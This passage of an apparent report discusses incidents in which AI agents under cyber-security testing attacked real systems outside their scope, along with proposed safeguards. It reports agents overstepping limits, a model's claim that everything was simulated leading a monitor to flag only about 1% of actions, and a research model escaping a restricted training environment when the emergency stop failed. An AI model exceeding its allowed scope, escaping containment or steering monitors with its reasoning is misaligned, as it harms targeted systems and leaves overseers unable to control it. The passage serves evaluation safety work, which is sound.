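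Monitoring during a run reduces realism less, at least while it stays in the background. It would have helped a great deal in the summer incidents, which took much longer to notice than to stop. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the first alert, but the agents had been active since 25 July, three days earlier. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August.

Real incidents are hard to spot during a cyber test because the model is already carrying out attacks as part of the test. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of harmless runs would stop at least 100 of them for every real incident. If the stopped runs were the most inventive ones, the test would also underestimate the model's abilities.

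A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. A monitor that Anthropic used to review transcripts afterwards would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In Anthropic's tests on the incidents, its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

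Anthropic also requires every prompt to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if access turns out to be on, but the statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and the model would have to explain the discrepancy. AISI's prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it did not explain how agents could use the open internet.

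An explicit limit makes the test a little less like a real attack, since criminals do not give their agents such rules. Its effect also weakens as the run continues. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope into Mythos 5's run, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time if it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so stating the limit once at the start is weak protection.

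Checking that a task can be solved as intended addresses a cause the incidents shared. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its benchmark, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. In Anthropic's January incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work, and it then started looking elsewhere.

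These checks can remove the tasks that testers most want. A task that nobody has solved may be broken, or it may be the first to reveal a new ability, and real attackers also face targets that they cannot break into. AISI's Zero Energy range has no planted route, so a tester would have to find a way through it to prove that one exists. A less drastic remedy is to let the agent stop. In Anthropic's replays, when the research model was clearly told that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. But an agent may also give up on a hard task that it could have solved, and the test would then understate its ability.

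OpenAI went furthest towards isolation, after another failure. On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and the emergency stop did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. It also reported that OpenAI's strongest models found further weaknesses when they attacked those environments. *Managing frontier AI risk*, the rules OpenAI published in November, requires training to stay offline and a job to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which must cut off the model's output within 35 seconds.

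Halting a test quickly doesn't make it less realistic, but running it offline may make it much less so, which would affect safety tests as well as tests of ability. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to conclude they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. More offline training could strengthen that tendency, and an offline test gives a model better grounds for that conclusion. Whenever Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm in Anthropic's simulated hacking task, they first stated, correctly, that the environment was fake.

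Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Although attacking a target known to be fake harms nobody and is often the assignment, the summer's agents gave the same justification while attacking real systems. A tester who accepts it in an isolated range will therefore miss the behaviour that the isolation is meant to contain.
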